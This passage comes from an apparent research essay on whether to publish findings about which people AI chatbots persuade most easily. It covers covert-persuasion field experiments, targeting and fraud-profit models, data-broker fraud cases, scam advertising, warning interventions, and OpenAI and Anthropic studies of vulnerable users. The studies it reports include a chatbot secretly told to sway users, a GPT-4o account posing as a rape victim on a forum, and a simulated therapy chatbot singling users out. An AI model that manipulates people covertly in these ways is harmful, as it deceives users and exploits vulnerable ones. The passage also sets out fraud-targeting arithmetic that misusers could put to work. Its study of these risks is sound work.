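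Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) came closer, with an $8.9 million campaign of social media advertisements before the 2020 American presidential election. The experiment included 2 million voters in five battleground states whom the campaign considered persuadable, partly because they knew little about politics. For eight months, a randomly chosen treatment group saw advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. On average, the campaign had no detectable effect on turnout. But turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a model had scored as leaning towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those it had scored as leaning towards Trump.

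The difference of 0.7 points is barely statistically significant (P = 0.036), and the researchers expect such differences to be modest even for large campaigns. A scoring model could still matter, because sending the advertisements only to Biden leaners would have turned a campaign with no average effect on turnout into one with a small positive effect. But the experiment doesn't show whether the "persuadable" voters were well chosen, because it included no other voters for comparison. It also measured turnout, and someone can change sides without becoming more or less likely to vote.

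### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a particular topic, which a user may never raise in everyday life. To measure how much this matters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot, with features like those of ChatGPT and Claude, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. About 4,400 enrolled and spent at least four weeks getting used to the chatbot. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

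For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued with 1,422 of these people about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It argued against the side each person had favoured. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without the instruction to argue. In the final survey, 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about a basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

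The secret instruction was mild. The chatbot was to wait until the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, then add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers had picked a topic on which persuasion should be easy, since few Americans have firm opinions about a basic income and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money.

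| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A single open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert hints. The effect of the hints was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations, and none of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect. It was similar in size to the effect that Coppock and colleagues found for ordinary campaign advertisements.

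### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to mention a basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. These changes helped raise the share to 60% by the end, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Even so, the chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

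Most political subjects would offer fewer chances to persuade people. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers also cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, that put elections and voting at about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms.

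But rarity doesn't explain everything. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who heard such an argument, the effect on them was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Hearing more arguments didn't seem to help either. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

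Both models that the platform used could persuade people when they argued openly, so weak models don't explain why the covert conversations persuaded so little. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, one open conversation about a basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers suspect that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The sentences about a basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in open ones.

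The effect of the remarks may also have faded over time. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the previous week. These comparisons are only suggestive, because people who talked about money just before the survey may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Even this restrained approach had drawbacks for the chatbot's provider. People in the covert group were more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. But they didn't trust it measurably less, or use it less during the study.

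### The researchers' caveats

Velez and colleagues think parts of their design made covert persuasion easier than usual. They chose an issue without strong party loyalties, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and nudged them towards economic topics. They would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

Other design choices may have made persuasion harder. A determined company could train a model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it, feed it slanted sources or let it argue more forcefully. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, which means they can't say how long either effect lasted. They add that a shift of this size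 could still matter in a close election.

### What selection might add

The study wasn't designed to test targeting. The researchers assigned people to covert persuasion at random, not because they seemed easy to persuade. They tailored the persuasion only by arguing against each person's existing view.

The study's comparisons between groups provide limited evidence about selection. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among the rest. The difference of 0.039 isn't statistically significant (P = 0.38), and that P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.13. The study was large for a field experiment but too small to tell whether trusting users are as persuadable as others or several times more so.

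Hints worked better on opponents of a basic income than on supporters (0.057 versus 0.022 standard deviations), but the open conversation worked better on supporters (0.42 versus 0.22). The chatbot slipped in arguments for a basic income more easily than arguments against it, so it raised the subject more often with opponents. A list of the people who respond most to hints could therefore be a poor guide to who would respond to an open argument.

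Rare openings limit a company that hides political messages in an ordinary assistant, but they don't protect people from every kind of persuader. A fraudster who telephones someone, or runs a chatbot that starts the conversation, chooses the subject, so he doesn't have to wait for the victim to mention savings.

A chatbot company could also argue openly with only the few users it expected to respond. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch covert persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same prompts and watching for changes in its answers. This works if the chatbot treats the auditors like everyone else. Auditors would need to pose as targets to catch a chatbot that singles people out, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did.

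## Estimating what the finding would add to misuse

How much a persuadability finding adds to misuse depends on the misuser's goal and on what they could already do without the finding. A campaign to shift opinions has a small effect on almost everyone it reaches, so better targeting improves its results only moderately. A fraudster gets nothing from most people and a lot from a few, so knowing who those few are can determine whether the fraud makes money.

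### Opinion campaigns

Suppose a campaign ranks a population by a persuadability score and talks only to the top fraction $q$. If the scores and the true effects both follow bell curves, the average effect on the people it reaches is

$$\mu + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the average effect over the population, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across people. $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the true effect, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $q$ of the population above it, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. The quotient $\varphi(z)/q$ is the average score of the people above that point, measured in standard deviations. Multiplying it by $\rho\sigma$ converts it to points of opinion.

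The invented chatbot company's figures fit $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.4$ and $q = 10\%$. Then $z$ is 1.28, $\varphi(z)$ is about 0.175 and $\varphi(z)/q$ is about 1.75, so the top tenth move 2 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 2.7 points, about a third more than the average.

A campaign that can pay for 10,000 conversations would therefore get 27,000 points of opinion change from the most persuadable tenth, compared with 20,000 from people picked at random. It could also get 27,000 points by holding 3,500 more conversations with random people, so the finding is worth the price of those extra conversations, which is not much if a chatbot conducts them. A campaign that can afford to talk to everyone gains nothing from the ranking, because it would reach the most persuadable tenth anyway.

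The gain grows if people differ more or if the score is more accurate. The table gives the average effect in the top tenth when the overall average is 2 points.

| | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| $\sigma = 4$ | 3.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

With $\sigma = 4$, a good score would nearly quadruple the effect. But about 31% of people would have to move away from the persuader's position, compared with 2% when $\sigma = 1$. This could happen on a divisive subject, where much of the benefit of a ranking would come from leaving hostile people alone. It is less plausible for general messages like those that moved every demographic group by about the same amount in the experiments Druckman reviewed.

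Nobody can measure $\sigma$ directly, because nobody can observe how a message affected one individual. But the formula needs only the product $\rho\sigma$, which researchers can estimate with a randomised experiment on a ranked population. In the example, the top tenth move 0.7 points more than average, and dividing by 1.75 gives a $\rho\sigma$ of 0.4. An editor can therefore use the paper's results to estimate how much a score would help an opinion campaign, provided those results come from people whose data wasn't used to build the score.

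Percentages can mislead when the average effect is close to zero. If $\mu$ were 0.1 instead of 2, the same ranking would raise the effect to 0.8 points, eight times as large, but the campaign would still move the people it reached by less than one point out of 100. Telling a chatbot to supply facts and evidence, which anyone can do, added more than that in the British experiments.

### Fraud

Most people would never pay a fraudster and a few would lose thousands, so a bell curve is a poor model of fraud losses. Suppose 1 person in 500 would pay a certain fraudster if he called. In a town of 100,000 people, 200 would pay, and 0.2% of random calls would succeed.

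Now suppose he has a list of 5% of the town that includes 60% of the people who would pay. Of the 5,000 people on it, 120 would pay, so his hit rate is 2.4%, twelve times what it would be without the list. If he can make only 100 calls, the list raises his chance of finding at least one payer from 18% to 91%.

That is a very good list, because it flags payers about 12 times as often as it flags everyone else. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives comparable ratios for medicine, where doctors have had decades of practice and millions of examples. Mammograms flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it, and the ratio for the decision to remove an appendix is about 7.8. Nothing in the psychology of susceptibility suggests that a personality questionnaire could do as well. A weaker list that flagged the same 5% but caught only 14% of the payers would raise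 the hit rate to 0.56%, slightly less than three times the rate for random calls.

A persuadability finding also covers only part of what makes someone a profitable victim. The person must have money and be able to send it irreversibly, and many of the most persuadable people may have little money.

### Why fraudsters need to be selective

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the fraudster as someone with a screening problem. Every approach to a person who won't pay is a false positive, and false positives cost time and money. If $N$ is the size of the population, the expected profit is

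$$R = \left(d\,t\,G - (1-d)\,f\,C\right)N$$

Here $d$ is the share of people who would pay, $G$ is the net gain from each of them, and $C$ is the cost of a failed approach. The fraudster approaches a fraction $t$ of payers and a fraction $f$ of non-payers. If he approaches everyone, $t$ and $f$ are both 1, and he makes money only when $d$ is greater than $C/(G+C)$. For example, if 1% of people would pay, $G$ must be more than 99 times $C$.

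If approaching everyone would lose money, a fraudster has to choose whom to approach. Approaching only the likeliest people reduces failures but misses most potential victims. Herley calculates the most profitable balance for a fraudster whose score ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time, and whose net gain is nine times his cost. He should approach 82% of the payers when one person in ten would pay, but only 34% when one in a hundred would. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts actual victims by a factor of 24.

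Herley argues that the absurd stories in emails about West African fortunes save fraudsters work. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the correspondence that follows takes a lot of effort. A ridiculous story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so most of those who reply are worth pursuing. In a catalogue of scam emails that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. If he is right, fraudsters who can send first messages cheaply already have a way to find gullible people that requires no psychology.

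Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is familiar and cheap, while a few better emails earn most of the money. This objection weakens his explanation of the emails, but the arithmetic of false positives still applies to any fraud in which each approach takes time or money.

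That arithmetic can also be used to estimate how much a better score would add. The table shows results from Herley's model for a fraudster whose net gain from a payer is 20 times the cost of a failed approach. Accuracy is the chance that the score ranks a random payer above a random non-payer. The percentages are the share of all payers the fraudster would approach to maximize profit.

| People who would pay | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
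|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 40% |

Raising the accuracy from 90% to 95% increases the number of victims by a third when payers are common and about elevenfold when they are rare. The improvement does more harm in the common case, where it adds roughly 1,700 victims among a million people, compared with six in the rare case. An ethics board should therefore ask how many extra victims there would be and what each would lose, because a phrase like "eleven times as effective" gives neither.

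Herley thinks fraudsters will rarely get such accurate scores by themselves. To learn who pays, a fraudster needs many examples of people who paid, and when payers are rare, he can't find enough of them without already having a good score. A company that studies millions of people doesn't have this problem. If it released a scoring model that predicted who would pay, it would give fraudsters a tool they couldn't easily build themselves.

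Fraudsters may also trust a score too much. Herley imagines one who believes that his score is 99% accurate, that a success brings in 100 times his costs and that 1 person in 1,000 would pay. If the true figures are 90%, 20 times and 1 in 10,000, he earns almost 7,000 times less than he expected. A persuadability finding that looked impressive among a chatbot's users but didn't hold for telephone calls could ruin a fraudster who relied on it.

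### Cheaper approaches

In a 2016 paper, Herley separates attacks whose costs barely rise with the number of targets, such as mass emails, from attacks that take effort for each target. The Nigerian fraud begins as the first kind and becomes the second when somebody replies. When Herley wrote, a person had to carry on the long conversation with each victim. An AI system that writes the replies removes much of that effort, which changes the value of a list of persuadable people.

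Suppose every payer in the invented town loses $1,000. The fraudster can call all 100,000 people and find 200 payers, or call the 5,000 people on the list and find 120.

| Cost per call | Profit from calling everyone | Profit from calling the list | Victims without the list | Victims with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$800,000 | $70,000 | 0 | 120 |
| $1 | $100,000 | $115,000 | 200 | 120 |
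| $0.10 | $190,000 | $119,500 | 200 | 200 |

If each call costs $10, the fraud is profitable only with the list. If each call costs ten cents, the fraudster earns more by calling everyone, so the list adds nothing. At prices in between, he earns slightly more by calling only the people on the list. Fewer people in this town then lose money, although he might use the time he saves to call another town.

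Cheap AI conversation would therefore make fraud worse, but a persuadability finding would add less to it. Herley points out, though, that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide and alerts rival fraudsters and the people who defend against fraud. Someone who calls only 5,000 people gives the bank and the police far fewer chances to notice, so a list of targets may still help fraudsters avoid attention long after it stops saving them money.

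### Lists for sale

Fraudsters can identify persuadable people more easily than political campaigns can. Nobody sends a fee to collect an imaginary prize unless someone asks for it, so every payment is an effect of the message and the fraudster needs no control group. A record of who paid therefore shows who was persuadable, at least by that kind of fraud. Companies that hold such records can build lists of these people without knowing why they paid.

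Epsilon, one of the largest marketing companies in the world, collected purchase records from its clients and used them to predict who would respond to each client's mailings. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle a criminal charge, according to the US Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. Epsilon admitted that employees in one unit had knowingly sold lists of likely responders to fraudsters between 2008 and 2017. The fraudsters sent letters promising a large prize or a personal psychic reading in exchange for a fee. The company sold them data on more than 30 million people, some of it originally from charities and other legitimate clients.

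Two of the employees went to prison, one for ten years and the other for four. One client bought nearly 100 lists and used the data to take more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, according to the US Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* (2024). That is an average of about $109 each, but the scheme defrauded more than 12,000 of them over 20 times. In January 2026, both men asked an appeal court to overturn their convictions (Konieczny, 2026, *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*). The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day* describes a proposed $42 million settlement with another marketing company, KBM Group, over similar sales.

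None of these documents compares the people on the lists with people picked at random, so they don't show how much the predictions improved the hit rate. A client that buys nearly 100 lists presumably finds them profitable, but the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) mentions another client that stopped mailing about three months after signing up. The salesman guessed that the first mailing had brought in too little money or that the client had gone to jail.

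The indictment also alleges that the salesman offered a new client data modelled on the victim lists of an astrology business that a court had just shut down. Records like these outlast the fraud that created them and are more useful to the next fraudster than a journal article about trusting people would be. But they only help a fraudster find people who resemble earlier victims. A psychological finding could be more dangerous if it identified people who would pay but whose purchases gave no sign of it.

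### Platforms that do the choosing

An advertiser on a large platform may not need a list either. In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in a story now on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to those documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's software matches advertisements to each user's interests. The software finds the people who respond to a fraudster's advertisement, so neither the fraudster nor anyone at Meta has to know what those people have in common.

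One document put the number of advertisements with clear signs of fraud at 15 billion a day, and another put Meta's income from them at about $7 billion a year. A Meta spokesman told Reuters the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He said the company fights scams aggressively and had cut users' reports of scam advertisements by 58% in 18 months. Reuters didn't report how many more scam advertisements a person sees after clicking on one, and clicking is a much smaller step than paying a scammer.

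Meta also charged suspected fraudsters more for advertising when it wasn't certain enough to ban them. In Herley's terms, this raises the cost of an approach, so fewer people should see the advertisements. The spokesman said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But a higher price also gives the remaining fraudsters more reason to seek a well-chosen audience, which the platform's software provides automatically.

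Legal businesses can use the same method to learn who responds. An English gambler, known in court as RTM, sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of cookies, processing of his data and targeted marketing between 2017 and 2019. He argued that these had led him to gamble and lose more. In 2025 a High Court judge ruled in his favour because his gambling problem had left him unable to consent freely enough.

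The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*. The judges held that consent depends on what the customer did and was told, and that the company doesn't have to prove what was in his mind. His vulnerability and anything the company knew about it were irrelevant to that question. They also held that the trial judge had no proper basis for finding that the company used cookies to send the customer personalised marketing, and was wrong to treat its profiling as necessarily unlawful. The case must go back to the High Court, on issues the judges had yet to settle.

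So the litigation hasn't established that the company singled RTM out because he was easy to influence, but it does show how little such a business would gain from someone else's research. A gambling company can see which offers each customer accepts and how much they then lose. It could find out who is most persuadable by varying the offers at random, within the legal limits on profiling.

### The apparent scarcity of AI persuasion

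Some writers doubt that AI persuasion has much effect outside the laboratory. Linch (2026) argues this in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch ranks current AI systems somewhere between the average person and the average professional persuader, although the experiments suggest a higher ranking.

The strongest of those experiments come from Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who published four of them in June 2026. AI systems given 8 to 15 minutes to change people's minds on a set topic did better than professional canvassers and expert debaters. The debaters matched the AI only after the researchers coached them and limited the AI's messages to the length of the debaters' own. In the fourth experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real money for a charity. Clark (2026),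 in *Import AI 462*, quotes the researchers' view that AI can out-persuade people and that the remaining question is where and for whom it will.

Linch accepts most of these results, with the reservation that the donations were fractions of a pound. If AI were as persuasive as a professional, though, Linch would expect to see much more AI persuasion in the world. Its effects, reach and apparent prevalence all look smaller than that, with some notable exceptions. Linch gives this general impression more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty. The eight-week field test supports this impression, since covert persuasion had almost no effect in it.

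An impression of this kind is better evidence about mass persuasion than about a fraudster with a good list. Polls and elections might show that an AI system was shifting the opinions of millions of people. But if it were taking the savings of a few hundred people, each of them would know only about their own loss, and some wouldn't know they had been talking to a machine. Linch gives an example of persuasion that its targets didn't recognise. Researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o argue on the ChangeMyView forum, where it posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Its accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of users.

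The effect of publishing the finding also depends on why AI persuasion is scarce. If the main obstacle is that few people will listen to a persuasive chatbot for long, a list of the people who will listen removes it, and the current lack of visible effects is a poor guide to what would happen after publication. If the obstacle is that platforms catch fraudulent accounts, or that fraudsters struggle to collect the money, the list changes much less. We can't tell which explanation is right from Linch's overall impression, because we would see the same lack of visible effects under any of them.

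People could also misuse a persuadability finding without using AI to persuade anyone. Epsilon's clients used paper letters. If an AI system discovered who is most persuadable, someone could exploit the finding by telephone, even if chatbots turned out to be bad at persuasion.

### Judging the addition

An editor or data custodian should compare the finding with the best method the misuser already has. In the invented town, a fraudster who makes 5,000 calls at random finds 10 victims. With the new list he finds 120, so the list adds 110. But if he could already buy a list of past responders from a dishonest broker, and 1.5% of the people on it would pay, he would find 75 victims without the new list, which would then add only 45.

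The comparison comes out differently for different users.

| User | What it has already | What the finding would add |
|---|---|---|
| Large platform | Records of how its users respond, and the means to experiment on them | An idea of what to look for |
| Advertiser on a platform | Software that finds people who respond | Little, unless the finding identifies people the software misses |
| Political campaign | Public records and some means of testing messages | A moderate gain, if the trait appears in records it holds |
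| Fraudster without such data | Cheap first messages, and perhaps an old list | Little from a general statement, potentially a lot from a scoring model |

The last row deserves the most attention, because fraudsters without platform data have the most to learn from the finding. They can't run an experiment on 230,000 people, and they have too few victims to learn from. A large company's published result would make up for both. They also have little to lose, whereas a platform that exploits its own users risks its reputation and a lawsuit.

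How much someone could misuse the finding depends on whether they can identify the people it describes. An outsider who has read only the general statement must guess which users are trusting, and if half the names on their list are wrong, they lose more than half the gain from targeting. Even the users they identify correctly may trust the chatbot but not other sources.

A scoring model that worked on public posts would spare a scammer this guesswork. If the company had also trained it on payments instead of opinions, the model would solve the problem that Herley thinks keeps most potential victims safe. To estimate the danger of releasing such a model, the company could give an independent team only the data an outsider could get, and have them measure how much the model improves on the lists outsiders can already make. The team could use past records, without approaching anyone.

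## Weighing what publication does for protection

A finding about who is most persuadable protects people only if someone acts differently because of it. An editor or ethics board should therefore ask what protectors could do with the finding that they can't do already, and in what form they would need it, just as it asks about fraudsters.

### Who would use the finding

| Protector | What they could do | What they need |
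|---|---|---|
| Bank or fraud service | Call customers at risk, or delay their unusual payments | Individual scores, because calls and delays are costly |
| Clinician | Ask a patient about money worries or persistent callers | A general statement, because the patient is in the room |
| Product designer | Change what a chatbot may say or remember | A general statement for changes that affect everyone, scores for safeguards that treat some users differently |
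| Regulator | Decide which practices to test or prohibit | A profile with effect sizes |
| The people themselves | Ask a relative to check a large payment | A general statement in which they recognise themselves |

Only banks and some designers need persuadability scores, and they would do best to calculate them from their own records. A bank knows which customers have sent money to fraudsters, so it can predict such payments directly instead of relying on someone else's model of opinion change. It could still use a general statement of the findings to choose which traits to examine.

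The condition in the last row is the hardest to meet. Someone who was widowed last month knows they are bereaved and can act on the advice that bereaved people should take extra care. But someone who trusts a chatbot too much probably thinks the trust is justified, and may assume a warning about overly trusting people is about others.

### Warnings and training

A published finding has already helped inspire one protection. Lin and colleagues, among others, had found that AI persuades people less if they distrust it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, built on that result and on older research showing that people resist persuasion once they recognise the intent behind it. They wrote a short notice explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade,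 and may present only one side of an issue.

The researchers tested the notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued with people about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Opinions moved about 48% less among people who had seen a warning (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable effect beyond that of the general notice.

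The 48% figure is rough. It is an average of percentages, and when the researchers averaged in points instead, the warning reduced opinion change by 2.1 points. Opinions in the control groups moved by 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction of less than half, although the two averages weight the experiments differently. But the AI usually argued against people's starting positions, so some of the 8.4 points may be extreme first answers drifting back towards the middle. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

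Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. That is encouraging, because a warning that made people distrust all AI would also lead them to ignore good advice. But Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the notice makes people resist helpful persuasion, such as an AI talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. Each participant also had only one conversation, and people may stop reading a notice they see every day.

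In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and became less susceptible to AI persuasion across several realistic scenarios. They also rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, but this didn't explain the protection, and people who rated their knowledge highly were no harder to persuade. A school or employer therefore couldn't use these self-ratings to find the people who most need the training.

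### Helping everyone or only the most persuadable

Neither of these studies aimed its help at susceptible people. Whether aiming would be better depends mainly on what the help costs. If people of kind $x$ have a chance $s(x)$ of paying a fraudster, a protection removes a share $r(x)$ of that risk, and each payment loses $L$, then protecting such a person saves money when

$$s(x)\,r(x)\,L > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of protecting one person. In the invented town, 200 of 100,000 people would pay the fraudster $1,000 each, and 120 of them are on a list of 5,000. Suppose a warning stops half of the payments. Orchinik and Rand's result makes that a convenient figure, but they measured political opinions, so the effect on fraud could be much larger or smaller.

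Warning someone on the list then saves $12 on average, and warning someone who isn't on it saves 42 cents. If the bank warns people through an app notice, which costs almost nothing per customer, it should warn everyone. If it warns them by phone at $10 a call, it should call only the people on the list.

The same reasoning favours showing a notice to all users at the invented chatbot company. If the notice halved the opinion change in everyone who saw it, showing it only to the most trusting tenth would prevent less than 14% of the change that showing it to everyone would prevent. The trusting users change their opinions more, but there are nine times as many other users.

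Protectors also need to know both $s(x)$ and $r(x)$, and a persuadability finding only helps them estimate $s(x)$. The people who are easiest to persuade may not be those a warning helps most. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely might believe it over the warning. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the effect of their warning varied between topics, but that doesn't tell us whether it varied between kinds of people. To find out, researchers would have to give the warning to a random half of each group and compare the results. Protectors would gain more from that study than from another ranking of who is most persuadable, though fraudsters could also use it to find people whom warnings don't help.

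### Attackers and defenders

Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on what each side could do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps those who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it. For a finding about who is most persuadable, these include fraudsters with a telephone and some personal data, but also small banks and charities for older people.

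Defenders can't patch people as they can software, because some of the habits that attackers exploit are too useful to give up. In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices. Trust in a chatbot is similar, since a user who checked every answer would lose much of the benefit of asking. Even a good warning therefore won't prevent all such persuasion.

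The table shows how much this matters by giving the number of victims in the invented town. The bank warns everyone on the list whenever it has the list, and a warning again stops half of the payments.

| | Nobody has the list | Bank and fraudster both have it | Only the bank has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster can make 5,000 calls | 10 | 60 | 7 |
| Fraudster can call everyone | 200 | 140 | 140 |

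If the fraudster can make only 5,000 calls, publishing the list creates 50 more victims, even though the bank uses it too. The warning would have to stop about 92% of payments to leave the town no worse off. If he can call everyone, the list is no use to him, and publication saves 60 people. So when AI makes fraudulent calls cheaper, publication favours the defenders more, since they may still need staff to make their calls.

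Publishing the list does no better in either row than giving it to the bank alone, which is a reason to consider restricted release for lists and scoring models. The case for publishing a general statement is stronger, because it gives the fraudster much less and reaches relatives, charities and designers at other companies, whom nobody would think to put on a list of approved recipients.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis, which they call preliminary, considers only how publication affects misuse and protection against it. Research has other benefits, such as better science, that could outweigh a modest increase in misuse.

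### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Two AI companies have already had to decide what to publish about vulnerable users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement. A language model first answered broad questions about each conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely, vulnerable or dependent on the chatbot. If an answer was yes, the model then answered related, narrower questions, such as whether the user was seeking support. No person read the conversations, and OpenAI kept the model's answers but not the text.

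The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Among about 6,000 of them, most showed any given sign rarely or never, but a few showed some signs in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these few.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran an experiment, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether participants typed or talked and what kind of topic they discussed. Those who spent longer with the chatbot ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it. People who tend to become strongly attached to others also ended up lonelier, and those who had used companion chatbots before or who trusted the AI more ended up more dependent.

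These results describe who fared badly, not who is persuadable. Everyone in the experiment used the chatbot, so there is no $Y(0)$, the outcome without it, and the researchers didn't control how long people used it beyond the daily minimum. They also measured trust at the end, when dependence on the chatbot may already have increased it. Fang and colleagues present the results about personal traits as hypotheses for later studies. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, advises against generalising.

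OpenAI published overall results and the exact questions the language model answered, but no users' conversations. Phang and colleagues also listed questions for future research, including whether certain kinds of users are more susceptible to a model that uses emotional cues to win their approval, and whether a company could identify those users by observing them. They were openly inviting others to look for something very close to a persuadability finding.

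### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic went further in looking for harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

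One AI model removed conversations unlikely to involve the risk, such as requests for help with code. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". It also graded four conditions that the researchers expected to raise the risk: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and treating it as an authority. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of its grades were within one step of theirs.

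About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About one in 1,300 showed severe potential for false beliefs, the most common kind of severe disempowerment potential. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Signs that the harm had actually happened were most strongly associated with attachment and with treating Claude as an authority.

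Sharma and colleagues also found that, in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Real users sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them, which makes the simulated therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues more worrying.

The link with vulnerability is weaker evidence than it looks. The same model graded vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcript, so a conversation that reads as troubled may get high grades for both. Vulnerable people may also have arrived with false beliefs or asked for more of the kind of advice that counts as disempowering. In many of the worst conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or tell them what to do. Showing that vulnerable people are easier to lead would take an experiment, and running one on people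 in crisis would be hard to justify.

Anthropic released its grading instructions and summaries of groups of similar conversations, but no raw conversations. Sharma and colleagues say they shared the instructions so others could compare different companies' chatbots. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this release seems to favour defenders. A fraudster can't use the instructions without chat records, and one who has records could ask a language model to find the lonely users without using the instructions. A regulator or rival company gains a common measure without having to invent one. The same is broadly true of OpenAI's questions.

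Protecting users from inside the company is a separate question from publication. Anthropic explains that its current safeguards mostly judge one exchange at a time, and that studying each user's activity as a whole could help it recognise patterns that build up over many conversations. A safeguard that did this would probably have to track how vulnerable each user seems. That record would be extremely useful to anyone who wanted to exploit those users, so the company would have to guard it as carefully as a scoring model.

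### The case against caution

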